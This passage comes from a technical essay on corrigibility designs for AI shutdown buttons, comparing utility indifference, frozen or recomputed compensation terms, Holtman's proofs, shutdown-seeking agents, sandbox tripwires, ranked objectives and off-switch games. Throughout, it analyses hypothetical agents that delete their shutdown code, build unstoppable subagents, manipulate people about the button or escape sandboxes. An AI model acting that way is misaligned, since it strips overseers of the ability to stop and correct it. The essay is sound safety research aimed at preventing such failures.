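| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes north, sensible betting requires the agent to back Southland, for 0.8 instead of 0.1. But sending the same bet south saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. Once the courier is going south, sensible betting requires the agent to back Northland instead. Sending that bet north saves the fee again and returns the agent to the first option, so its preferences form a cycle. The post shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

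One reader's reply translates the story into shutdown terms. A win for Northland stands for no shutdown. Sending the courier north means behaving in a way that looks dangerous, so that people will probably press the button. Betting on Northland means starting long projects that are useful only if the agent keeps running, and betting on Southland means doing cautious work that it can drop at any moment.

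The agent of Soares and colleagues makes bad bets because it satisfies weak indifference. In the post's example, the agent is offered a bet on its own shutdown, in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days, so the bet cannot affect whether the button is pressed. One extra paperclip is created if nobody presses the button, and a million are destroyed if somebody does. The agent accepts because the bet raises E[U_N | no press] by 1 and the compensating term makes up for any loss after a press. If the chance of a press is 99 percent, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average.

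Causal indifference does no better here. If an agent gives each outcome of the war a weight of one half, it values sending a Northland bet north at 0.5 and a Southland bet north at 0.4, although their real expected utilities are 0.1 and 0.8.

Neither condition involves a compensating term, so adjusting such a term cannot avoid the proof's conclusion. Designers must give up at least one condition, and the post recommends violating one or both in limited ways whose effects they can bound.

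The reader who translated the story would give up the sensible betting condition. In the reply's example, which is a larger-scale version of Example 25, an AI has the task of raising human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, so sensible betting favours the faster virus. This is a fair objection to the condition, because the chances are equal only thanks to what the virus does to people. But the reader's proposed remedy, a weighted version of the causally indifferent objective, would choose the virus too, because the virus is still faster when the button is held unpressed in both cases.

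### Compensation that takes the news into account

Another repair, which keeps the sensible bets, was proposed by a commenter called Karl in the thread below So8res's announcement. Karl suggested calculating the compensation after the agent has made its observation. If the button is pressed, the agent receives U_S plus the best U_N it could still have achieved minus the best U_S, a sum like Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward. The agent therefore plans as if it would go on pursuing U_N even after a press.

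This removes the agent's incentive to build the arm. The best achievable U_N after tails is 0, so a press on tails is worth 0, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The agent also refuses the sealed bet, since the million lost paperclips now count in full.

A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* (2025), a post that reproduces a discussion of shutdown buttons from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came up with this idea within minutes, then learned that it was Armstrong's method with a known fix for managing the news. In the comment's version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when Alice presses it, his reward rises by £10 to cover the difference,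 so he has no reason to interfere with the button. The commenter considers the narrow problem of switching goals solved.

The forum proof shows that an agent that bets sensibly must sometimes violate weak indifference, and Bob does. Suppose a friend has promised him £100 if Alice never presses. The adjustment covers his walking time but not the lost £100, so he would give up as much as £50 to lower the chance of a press by half. Extending the adjustment to cover such losses would again produce an agent that accepts the sealed bet. The warehouse agent has the same problem if its suppliers stop delivering when they hear that the button has been pressed. A tester should therefore list everything the agent values that depends on the press, apart from the change of goals itself.

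The commenter acknowledges another weakness in Bob. He will not take a route that is one minute longer but passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral, or spend even a second preparing for a change of destination, because the adjustment compensates him for being badly placed when the destination changes.

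## Testing self-modification and delegation

Pressing an agent's shutdown button may not stop its work if the agent has rewritten its code to ignore the button or handed the work to a machine without one. Soares and colleagues wrote their fourth requirement, on subagents and successors, to rule this out. Thorstad and Thornley both leave this requirement out of their discussions.

### Why a shutdown routine is not enough

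The simplest way to make an agent stop is to write a routine that suspends it when somebody presses a button. The Arbital entry on utility indifference explains why this fails once the agent can edit its own code. An agent that still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts that the routine would reduce its output, will remove the routine and may hide the change.

The agent's utility function therefore needs to give it a reason to want the routine, so that it would write the routine itself if it found it missing. Adding U_S to the utility function is supposed to supply that reason, but the compensating term cancels it.

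### Theorem 6

Soares and colleagues illustrate this problem with an agent that is about to write the software controlling all the heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes some time and computing power. Even if U_S heavily penalizes the agent when the machines keep running after a press, an exactly balanced agent will not give up any U_N to make them stop.

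To prove this, let "keep" be the first action that includes the stop routine and "drop" the one that leaves it out. As before, v_N is the expected U_N of a first action if nobody presses the button. Let v_S be its expected U_S if somebody does. Dropping the routine gains ε under U_N and loses δ under U_S, where both are greater than zero:

- v_N(drop) = v_N(keep) + ε
- v_S(drop) = v_S(keep) − δ

By Theorem 4, the expected utility of a first action is its v_N, whatever the chance of a press. Dropping the routine is therefore worth ε more than keeping it, and δ cancels out. **Theorem 6: the agent prefers the action with the higher v_N, however small ε is and however large δ is.**

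When the agent drops the routine, the utility it expects from U_S after a press falls by δ, but the penalty half of *f* also shrinks by δ, so the two changes cancel. The bonus half rises by ε, so the agent gains ε even if the programmers press the button and the cranes keep swinging. It would make the same choice if it were 99 percent sure of a press.

If the two actions have the same v_N, the theorem does not apply and the agent is indifferent between them. If neither action carries a penalty, the agent may keep the routine, and the tester would learn nothing from that. The test therefore needs a small penalty for keeping the routine.

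Computing the compensation late does not help either. The robot in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* can gain by avoiding the button state or by turning itself into an agent that has no button. Carey suggests setting the compensation to what the robot would expect to get if it avoided shutdown. That removes the gain from escaping the button, but a robot that could work slightly faster without its shutdown code would still have a reason to delete the code.

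### Recomputing the term or freezing it

The term *f* offsets the utility the agent would lose by damaging its shutdown behaviour, but only if the agent recomputes *f* for each action it considers. A designer could instead compute *f* once and freeze it, so that such damage lowers the agent's utility.

Suppose the warehouse agent expects 100 from carrying on and 20 from shutting down, so the compensating term is 80. The chance of a button press is 10 percent. By deleting its shutdown code, the agent would free some memory and gain 0.01 under U_N, but lose 50 under U_S if somebody pressed the button.

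| Action | Term after a press | Worth without a press | Worth after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 80 | 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 | 100 |
| Delete it, term recomputed | 130.01 | 100.01 | −30 + 130.01 = 100.01 | 100.01 |
| Delete it, term frozen | 80 | 100.01 | −30 + 80 = 50 | 95.009 |

The agent deletes the code for a gain of 0.01 if the term is recomputed, but keeps it if the term is frozen, because deletion would then lower its expected utility by 4.991. With the frozen term, it would refuse to delete the code for any gain below about 5.56.

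The frozen term causes a different problem when the agent's prospects change. Suppose a new conveyor belt raises the value of carrying on by 100, to 200. Shutdown is still worth 20 + 80 = 100, so the agent will now give up as much as 10 to rule out the 10 percent chance of a press. The lottery ticket caused the same drift with a fixed payment. The code also loses its protection. Once the agent has blocked the button, the loss of 50 can never occur, so the agent deletes the code to gain 0.01.

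The same thing can happen without any drift if blocking the button reduces the agent's utility only slightly. Deleting the code and blocking the button together are worth 100.01 minus the utility lost by blocking, while doing neither is worth 100, so the agent does both if blocking loses less than 0.01. A frozen term therefore protects the shutdown code only as long as influencing the button reduces the agent's utility enough.

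### Inconsistent over time, or indifferent to shutdown

The Arbital entry reports a general argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both co-wrote *Corrigibility*, that leads to the same choice. Their offset is the agent's maximum expected utility under its normal utility function minus its maximum under the shutdown utility function. These maxima change as the agent makes a sequence of decisions, so the correct offset changes too. The agent can treat future offsets in two ways.

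It can judge its whole future by today's offset, even though it will compute a new one tomorrow. It is then inconsistent over time, because it does not approve of what its later self will do. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to bring a new conveyor belt, which makes carrying on worth 200, or a breakdown, which makes it worth 0. The average is 100, so today's offset is 80 and today's agent values a press at 100 in either case. Its later self will recompute the offset and leave the button alone. By today's offset, that is worth

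- after a new belt: 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190
- after a breakdown: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

which averages 100. Today's agent would rather have a later self that keeps the offset at 80. That self would pay 1 to block the button after a new belt, for a total of 199, and would press the button after a breakdown, for a total of 100. The average is 149.5. If the agent can edit its own code, it therefore has a strong reason to remove the step that recomputes the offset. It turns itself into an agent with a frozen term, and then drifts as one.

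Alternatively, the designers can build the future offsets into the utility function, so that the agent judges each possible future by the offset it would have then. This makes the agent consistent, but anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the offset by the same amount. The agent therefore behaves as if the normal utility function were its entire utility, and it has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Arbital expresses the suspicion behind this argument as a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

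The argument does not cover every form of compensation. Soares and colleagues say that the version Armstrong was about to publish in 2015 avoids this failure, but the agent then acts as if it held incorrect beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

### Armstrong on self-improvement

Armstrong had already considered self-improving agents in 2010, and was moderately optimistic. He treats the correction as a filter that turns any utility function into an indifferent one, and applying it a second time changes nothing. In the earlier example, the correction made a tidy shutdown worth 105 and an untidy one 95. Their average equals the 100 for carrying on, so a second correction would add zero. Conversely, any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event.

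An AI that redesigns itself will adopt a new utility function if it judges that doing so serves its current one better. Armstrong thought it evident that such an AI would replace one indifferent utility function with another indifferent one, unless indifference put it at a disadvantage. An exactly balanced agent gains nothing by starting to care about the event, so it has no motive of its own to drop the filter. If the programmers also code the filter in one central place where they can easily verify it, the AI would find it hard to secretly switch to a function without indifference.

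He warned that indifference could become a disadvantage, for example if another agent swore to blow up every AI that had it. He also warned that the AI could leave the filter alone and change something the filter does not touch, such as the utility of defecting in worlds where the event never takes place. He concluded that the assumption is "not automatically true" and that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent needs great care.

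Even if the assumption holds, it preserves less than the fourth requirement demands. The agent that deletes its shutdown code under a recomputed term values both branches at 100.01, so it is still indifferent to the button but can no longer shut down. This matters less in Armstrong's original scenario, where explosives destroy the AI whether or not it cooperates. A button that relies on the agent's own code, or on the code of machines it has built, does not guarantee shutdown.

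### Holtman's proofs

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* makes the most developed case that an agent can keep its shutdown behaviour. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached their negative result partly because they modelled the utility function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else can change it. The agent judges the future by its current reward function, but predicts that each later version of itself will act on whatever function that version has.

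In the step when somebody presses the button, Holtman's agent receives V(R_N) − V(R_S). The subtracted term is what an agent running the original R_S would achieve from that point. If the agent has rewritten its R_S, it will achieve less as measured by the original R_S, but the subtracted term stays the same, so the compensation doesn't cover the loss.

If the shutdown code in the deletion example is treated as part of the reward function, then after a press the agent gets −30 from its altered behaviour, plus 100.01, minus the 20 that the original would have achieved, for a total of 50.01. Deletion then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100.01 + 0.1 × 50.01 = 95.01, against 100 for keeping the code, so the agent keeps it. Its compensation still adjusts when a new conveyor belt arrives.

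Holtman proves more generally that, if there is any chance of a press, an ordinary action has a higher value than one that is identical except that it alters R_S enough to change later behaviour. In the car factory, the agent could change the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to some other number. It refused to raise the reward to 1 or more, which would have made petrol cars at least as good as electric ones. It was indifferent about raising it to 0.5, since it would still have built only electric cars.

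The proof compares actions that are otherwise equal, so it shows only that the incentive to preserve R_S is greater than zero. To measure this incentive, Holtman had a cat offer the agent new petrol cars to remove its correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, and the successor it created then lobbied to postpone the press. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty too high, because the agent might divert resources into protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and anyone could extort two cars from it with a barely credible threat.

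The proof that the whole agent is corrigible excludes such offers because its first condition is that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. Holtman thinks some version of this condition is unavoidable, since no agent can stay corrigible in a world with an unstoppable weasel that chews through its wiring. The condition is reasonable, but it rules out the situations in which the agent would gain from modifying itself, so the proof isn't evidence that an agent will turn down such a change.

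### Damage outside the agent's code

Holtman's criticism of the 2015 model applies to the agent's own reward function but not to the cranes. If the agent builds machines that cannot stop, an agent running the original R_S would be stuck with the same machines. The subtracted term therefore falls along with the real value, and the agent is compensated for the loss.

Holtman's simulations confirm this. In one, a physical process was going to disable the agent's ability to build electric cars at time step 10, after the button press. The agent could prevent this at step 3 by building one car fewer. It did not do so, built electric cars for three steps after the press, and then stood idle. In another, the agent could build a second assembly line for petrol cars, controlled by a subagent that either obeyed or ignored a stop signal. The two versions cost the same, and the agent was indifferent between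 them.

To repair this, Holtman adds a sixth requirement: the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators needed for a minimally successful shutdown. A new term subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent running R_S, starting from the current state of the world, could achieve less than a threshold, set to 5 in the simulations. The same penalty applies in the imagined future that the agent is compensated for, so the timing of the button press doesn't matter and the term gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this term, the agent gave up the car to protect its electric line, and chose the stoppable subagent.

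The threshold protects only a minimum, so if shutdown is worth 20, the agent can still let that value fall to 5 without penalty. It also protects only what R_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that builds petrol engines. R_S counts only finished cars, so an unstoppable engine line does not lower the agent's reward after a button press, and none of the simulated designs gives the agent a reason to avoid building one.

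For such cases, Holtman relies mainly on the agent's ordinary interests. An agent that is unsure which subgoals it will pursue later does better with subagents that it can stop and redirect. Society could also make sure that the cheapest components on the market have a stop function. Both points are plausible, but they hold only if a stop function is an advantage under U_N. Where it is a net disadvantage, as on the construction site, Theorem 6 applies again. Holtman welcomes additional safety layers and lists safely stopping subagents that work on subgoals as an open problem.

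### Giving shutdown a weight of its own

Causal indifference evaluates actions as if the shutdown request came from outside. It drops the compensating term, so nothing offsets a loss in shutdown utility. In the deletion example, keeping the code is worth 100 + 20 = 120 and deleting it is worth 100.01 − 30 = 70.01, so the agent keeps it. The loss of 50, from 20 to −30, counts in full however likely a press is.

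The construction site example violates the condition on the ability to obey that *Human Control* sets for utility indifference. The best first action for U_N leaves out the stop routine, so the agent cannot halt the cranes later. The example does meet the weaker condition for causal indifference, which requires only that some obedient policy exists. If the agent can build stoppable cranes, a large enough penalty for disobedience makes it build them.

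Their model also defines shutdown to cover the agent and all its subagents, but in practice somebody has to decide what counts as a subagent. The warehouse agent might build a robot that delivers crates, or sign a contract with a haulage firm that delivers them whatever happens to the agent. The crates get delivered either way, but only the robot looks like a subagent. Holtman raises a similar case in which the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After a press the agent would presumably stop the subsidy, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club, or prevent the members from carrying on with their own money.

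The agent must also give some weight to how well a shutdown would go, even before anyone presses the button. Telling it to keep its options open is not enough. Suppose one plan lets the agent either carry on or shut down later, but shutting down by then would wreck the warehouse. An agent that valued only flexibility would choose that plan over a less flexible one that left the warehouse safe.

*Corrigibility Transformation* instead penalises the creation of bad subagents directly. Hudson's basic design rewards the agent as if it had refused updates, and an extension also lets the agent refuse them on behalf of all its descendant agents. A subagent that accepts correction then looks as useful as one that does not, so the agent has no reason to avoid building it. The agent also loses more for creating an incorrigible subagent than the whole range of value at stake in its task.

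The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such subagents. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests approximating the list in the short term with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would leave out the haulage contract.

Hudson addresses self-modification without listing its possible forms. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the agent's goal, or to how the agent evaluates it, comes too late to affect the reward. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to tamper, even for certain goals that the agent has learned slightly incorrectly.

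### What preserving shutdown should cost

The fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth, which requires the agent to otherwise maximise U_N. An agent that only maximised U_N would take the 0.01 and delete its shutdown code. Theorem 5 guarantees that the utility-indifferent agent chooses its first action exactly as that maximiser would, so it deletes the code too. Soares and colleagues conclude that this failure is central to the balancing technique and harder to fix than managing the news, for which they suggest counterfactual reasoning.

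They also ask how much time and effort the agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. It should not preserve it "at all costs", because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. Large penalties have nearly the same effect. Suppose a causally indifferent agent loses 20,000 boxes for disobeying, and one more inspection of its cranes would cut the chance that they ignore a command from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. The inspection is worth 20 boxes to the agent, a fifth of a 100-box job, even if nobody is likely to press the button.

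The constructions differ in the price they put on preservation. This table gives the largest gain in U_N that each agent would refuse in order to avoid a loss of 50 under U_S, assuming that it cannot influence the button and does not discount the future:

| Construction | 10% chance of a press | 0.1% chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed term *f* | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen term | 5.56 | 0.05 |
| Holtman's term, change to the reward function | 5 | 0.05 |
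| Holtman's term, damage to equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Causal indifference | 50 | 50 |

No entry is correct in itself. An agent that refuses only 0.05 may be sensible if presses are that rare. But the programmers want the button for cases where the agent's estimates are wrong, and its estimate of the chance of a press may be wrong too.

The constructions that protect shutdown all weaken the fifth requirement. Holtman explicitly allows the agent to depart from U_N where the penalty for poor shutdown prospects applies. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims no loss of performance when nobody requests an update, but for the version that covers subagents, Hudson measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty. Anyone who claims that a design meets all five requirements should therefore state how much U_N the agent will give up, and for what.

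A tester can measure that amount by offering the agent a small gain for weakening its shutdown behaviour and raising the offer until it accepts. The offer should take at least three forms: a change to the agent's own code, a subagent without a stop function, and damage to equipment that a safe shutdown needs. An agent may refuse one form and accept another. The tester should repeat the offers with a lower chance of a button press. If the agent refuses them all, the tester should improve its prospects under U_N and check whether it starts to interfere with the button, because an agent with a frozen term will refuse the offers but still interfere.

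No finite series of tests can settle what an agent's descendants will eventually do. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound on the chance that an agent violates its safety goals over many rounds, including rounds in which it creates other agents. The proof assumes that every new agent inherits the same values. Nayebi shows that without this assumption, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that does something forbidden if the program halts and otherwise stays idle. A procedure that could judge every such agent could also be used to determine whether any program halts, which no procedure can do. The check can be done efficiently over a limited number of steps, so a tester should state how many steps a passing result covers.

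## Repairs that use a margin

An exactly balanced agent has no preference about its button, so a small error can make it want the button pressed or not pressed, and it has no reason to keep its shutdown code. Several designs instead give the agent a strict preference for safe behaviour. If obeying is worth 10 more to an agent than its best alternative, an error of 1 in either value does not change what it does. The same four tests apply to these designs as to utility indifference: what a small error does, what happens when the agent learns the relevant quantities, whether it influences the button, and whether it stays safe when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

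### Agents that seek shutdown

The most direct way to create a strict preference is to make shutdown the goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to shut down, with obstacles that keep them from doing so too soon. For example, the programmers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the agent has finished a job. The agent does the job because that is its easiest route to the button.

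This design tolerates errors in the value assigned to shutdown. The agent's only goal is to be shut down, so it ranks its actions by the chance that they lead to shutdown, whether shutdown is worth 100 or 300. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent with the precise weighting that utility indifference requires. To train theirs, they would put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for each press.

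The shutdown goal also works as a tripwire. If opening the safe takes hacking skills, an agent that learns to hack will use them to switch itself off, and the programmers will find out that it could hack. If they worry about the agent gaining internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. Unlike most goals, shutdown also stops the agent from gathering more resources to check that it succeeded. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep doing this, because it can never be quite sure that it has made them.

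The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who expected such an agent to manipulate or frighten people into pressing the button. Suppose the warehouse agent has a 95 percent chance of being shut down if it packs every box, since the programmers may keep it on for another job, and a 99 percent chance if it drives a forklift into the shelves. It will drive into the shelves, and changing the reward does not help because both actions lead to the same reward.

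Goldstein and Robinson reply that the programmers can make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than work. They suggest a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. If an agent misbehaves anyway, the programmers switch it off, adjust the setup and try again. Trying again is reasonable when the first misbehaviour is minor, such as a broken shelf, but it offers little protection against an agent whose first misbehaviour is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether a good enough environment is possible for a superintelligent agent.

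The programmers also have to stop the agent from shutting down too early. In one game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the robot receives a large reward for shutting down, so it shuts down whether or not its reward function is faulty, and the human gains nothing.

Learning can also give an agent the wrong goal. If it was rewarded for pressing a button, it may come to value the press itself, and then disable the button so that it can press it without shutting down. Or it may learn to maximise the number of its shutdowns, which gives it a reason to protect itself between them.

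The design does worst on self-modification and delegation. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. They expect it to build subagents that also seek shutdown, because it would worry about unsafe subagents just as people do. That argument is weak, since nothing a subagent does can frustrate the agent's goal once the agent is off, so the agent needs safe subagents only until then. They also warn that an agent that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

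### Shutdown as a safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives an AI the primary goal of shutting down and, if it cannot, the secondary goal of helping people with their task. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments) with a simple, fast shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and the inner one is just strong enough that an escape would worry the designers.

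The designers must make sure that any dangerous ability is enough to open the inner sandbox. To catch an AI that gains free access to the web, they could set up a public website where a single visit releases the AI. To catch an AI that could manipulate people, they could offer puzzles about what other people think, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

Conitzer lists several ways an AI could do harm on its way to shutdown. It could blow up the world, create other AIs to make sure it really is off, or delay while it makes conditions more favourable for its plan. It might also help similar AIs to shut down, expecting that they would probably do the same for it. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down, because an AI that only wants to press the button may find a way to press it and stay on, and one that only wants to be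 off may find a destructive way to get there.

An informal theorem sets out what the design needs. People never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level for which four things hold:

- An AI at the lower level can escape from the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI between the two levels before they try a more powerful one.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
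- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers them mainly to show how hard it is to build a foolproof setup. The strength of the inner sandbox must also fall within a tolerance band. If the sandbox is too weak, the AI leaves before doing any work, and if it is too strong, the AI can manipulate people before it can escape. The designers have to get the strength within this band for every dangerous ability, including ones they have not thought of. The fourth assumption depends on people, who may respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI stays in.

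A puzzle that takes the AI years to solve can also be dangerous, because people may depend on the AI by then. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves at once or never. Designers can add the shutdown goal to almost any other safety method. Partial success may still help, because an AI may trigger one tripwire even if the designers forgot another.

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi gives the agent five objectives and adds them up with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on safety. The weights in this table are an example, for a task utility that lies between −1 and 1:

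| Component | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off | α₁ = 80 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the off-switch stays as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 otherwise | α₂ = 60 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent states is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 40 |
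| Caution | 0 if the action leaves a list of other measures unchanged, down to −1 otherwise | α₄ = 30 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must fall from top to bottom and leave these gaps, where *c* is the size of the smallest caution penalty above zero:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + B × α₅
- α₄ > 2B × α₅ / *c*

If *c* is 0.1, the three conditions are 80 > 56, 40 > 16 and 30 > 20, so the example meets all three. Nayebi proves that when the conditions hold, the agent in a single round always asks first, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and maximises task utility only within those limits.

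Small errors do limited damage. Each gap leaves a margin:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B × α₅ = 48
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B × α₅ = 48
- Δ₃ = *c* × α₄ − 2B × α₅ = 1

Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned objective, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The chance that the agent acts without asking, lies or causes a side effect is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4 × ε_model)

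If both errors are 0.01, this comes to 1.04 × 0.05, or about 5 percent. Halving the errors halves the bound.

This requires considerable accuracy. The example weights add up to 211, so an error of 0.01 is about one part in 20,000, and no possible history may have a larger error. Nayebi's abstract describes the components as learned to a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a worst-case bound, which a small average error does not guarantee. An agent that compares many plans will tend to find the histories in which its model is most wrong, as it does with a learned compensating term.

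The third gap raises another difficulty, since no weight is large enough if penalties can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the caution component averages ten measures. An action that certainly spoils one of them incurs a penalty of 0.1, but an action with a 1 percent chance of spoiling it incurs one of only 0.001, and α₄ would then have to exceed 2,000. Nayebi suggests either rounding every penalty up to a fixed step or ignoring penalties below a threshold. If penalties are rounded up, a learned model that never predicts exactly zero change will penalise harmless actions too, while a threshold leaves small harms unpenalised.

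For influence over the button, the agent gets its margin by asking permission for everything, which Carey thought would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. The agent also chooses whichever true, low-impact message brings the most task utility. Nayebi relies on the caution component to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. A progress report that leaves out a broken conveyor belt may lead to nothing irreversible, so the caution component might not block it.

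One of the caution measures can record whether the agent's values are unchanged, which gives it a reason not to rewrite them. Subagents inherit the same values by assumption. Over many rounds, however, the margins have to cover everything the agent might gain later by misbehaving now. Each must exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. With the example weights and γ = 0.9, this is about 3,800, while the smallest margin is 1.

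Larger weights do not solve this. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, because no caution penalty exceeds 1. The ranking and the gaps require the weights to add up to more than 4.5 × α₄, so the condition can hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, that is, if γ is below 0.1. An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to anything beyond the next box. More patient agents may still behave well, but the theorem does not cover them.

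Nayebi also gives a condition under which the human does at least as well over many rounds as by shutting the agent down at the start. The expected task utility in the worst safe round must be at least B, the highest value task utility can take. The condition can therefore hold only when every safe round reaches this maximum in expectation, so this part of the guarantee is again a knife-edge condition that allows no error.

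### Constraints and duties

If safety is a weighted term in the objective, a large enough reward could in principle outweigh it. A constraint instead removes unsafe policies from the agent's options. Carey and Everitt's constrained optimisation allows only policies that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human vigilant, and it requires obedience and vigilance with probability 1.

The reward function U_N can be badly wrong without breaking these constraints or undermining shutdown, but errors in the constraints themselves do undermine it. Carey and Everitt prove that for any policy with a lapse in obedience or vigilance, however rare, there is some possible set of human values under which the human would have been better off shutting the agent down. Suppose an agent is worth 1 to its user but ignores one shutdown request in a thousand. If the user requests shutdown every time and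 each disobedience does 5,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 5, which exceeds the agent's worth. They conclude that no weaker requirement would guarantee human control, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of it.

Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, so in practice designers need substitutes. Carey and Everitt mention AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to spell out the consequences of their plans, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. If the agent maximises reward among policies that pass an approximate check, it will favour any that pass by mistake. The check therefore has to be accurate for the policies the agent finds most rewarding.

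Even if the constraints hold exactly, the agent keeps some influence over people. It could cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it carry on, because the good outweighs the harm. The design handles delegation better, because obedience includes shutting down every subagent.

In *Absolutist AI*, Mitchell Barrington proposes duties instead of constraints on a whole policy. The agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, but it has a duty not to interfere with a press and a duty to comply with one. It compares actions first by how well they fulfil its duties and uses expected value only to break ties, so U_N and U_S don't need to be balanced.

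A duty that forbade every risk of interference would forbid nearly everything, so Barrington rounds the expected weight of a violation. Suppose interfering with the button has a weight of −100 and the agent rounds to the nearest 10. A plan with a 4 percent chance of interfering counts as −4, which rounds to 0, so the agent may choose it for any gain. A plan with a 6 percent chance counts as −6, which rounds to −10, so the agent rejects it if a plan without such a risk is available. A small error in the estimated risk affects this choice only when the risk is near 5 percent.

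The agent could also split a large risk into small ones. Twenty-five separate plans with a 4 percent risk each together give a 64 percent chance of interfering at least once. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer once the agent has taken risks, which requires the agent to keep an accurate record of them.

Barrington describes two ways to train such an agent. The first punishes it for taking a forbidden risk even when all goes well. For example, it would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. The second uses two modules, one that proposes actions to maximise reward and one that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. The proposing module learns which actions the other will veto, but it can also learn which ones the other wrongly allows.

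The agent still prefers that the button not be pressed, so it has a motive to prevent a press by any method that its duties do not cover. Barrington accepts that the agent will look for loopholes, so the designers must state the duties precisely and train them in fully. Whether a duty not to interfere forbids sending a reassuring progress report or building a new machine without a stop function depends on how the duty is worded and what the agent learned from it.

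### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

The remaining design gives the agent its own reason to leave the switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has a plan but does not know how valuable the plan is to a human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to pursue whatever the human wants, so the human's decision gives it useful information.

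Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and the robot thinks it is worth 10 with probability *p*. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. If the human always decides correctly, asking is worth 10*p*, because the human stops the bad plans. If the human makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is therefore better than acting as long as *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, as long as the human errs less often than the robot expects its own plan to be bad:

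| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Human error rate at which acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error |

The margin is large when the robot is uncertain and zero when it is certain. In the last row, the robot is exactly indifferent, so any human error makes it prefer to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the human has limited rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

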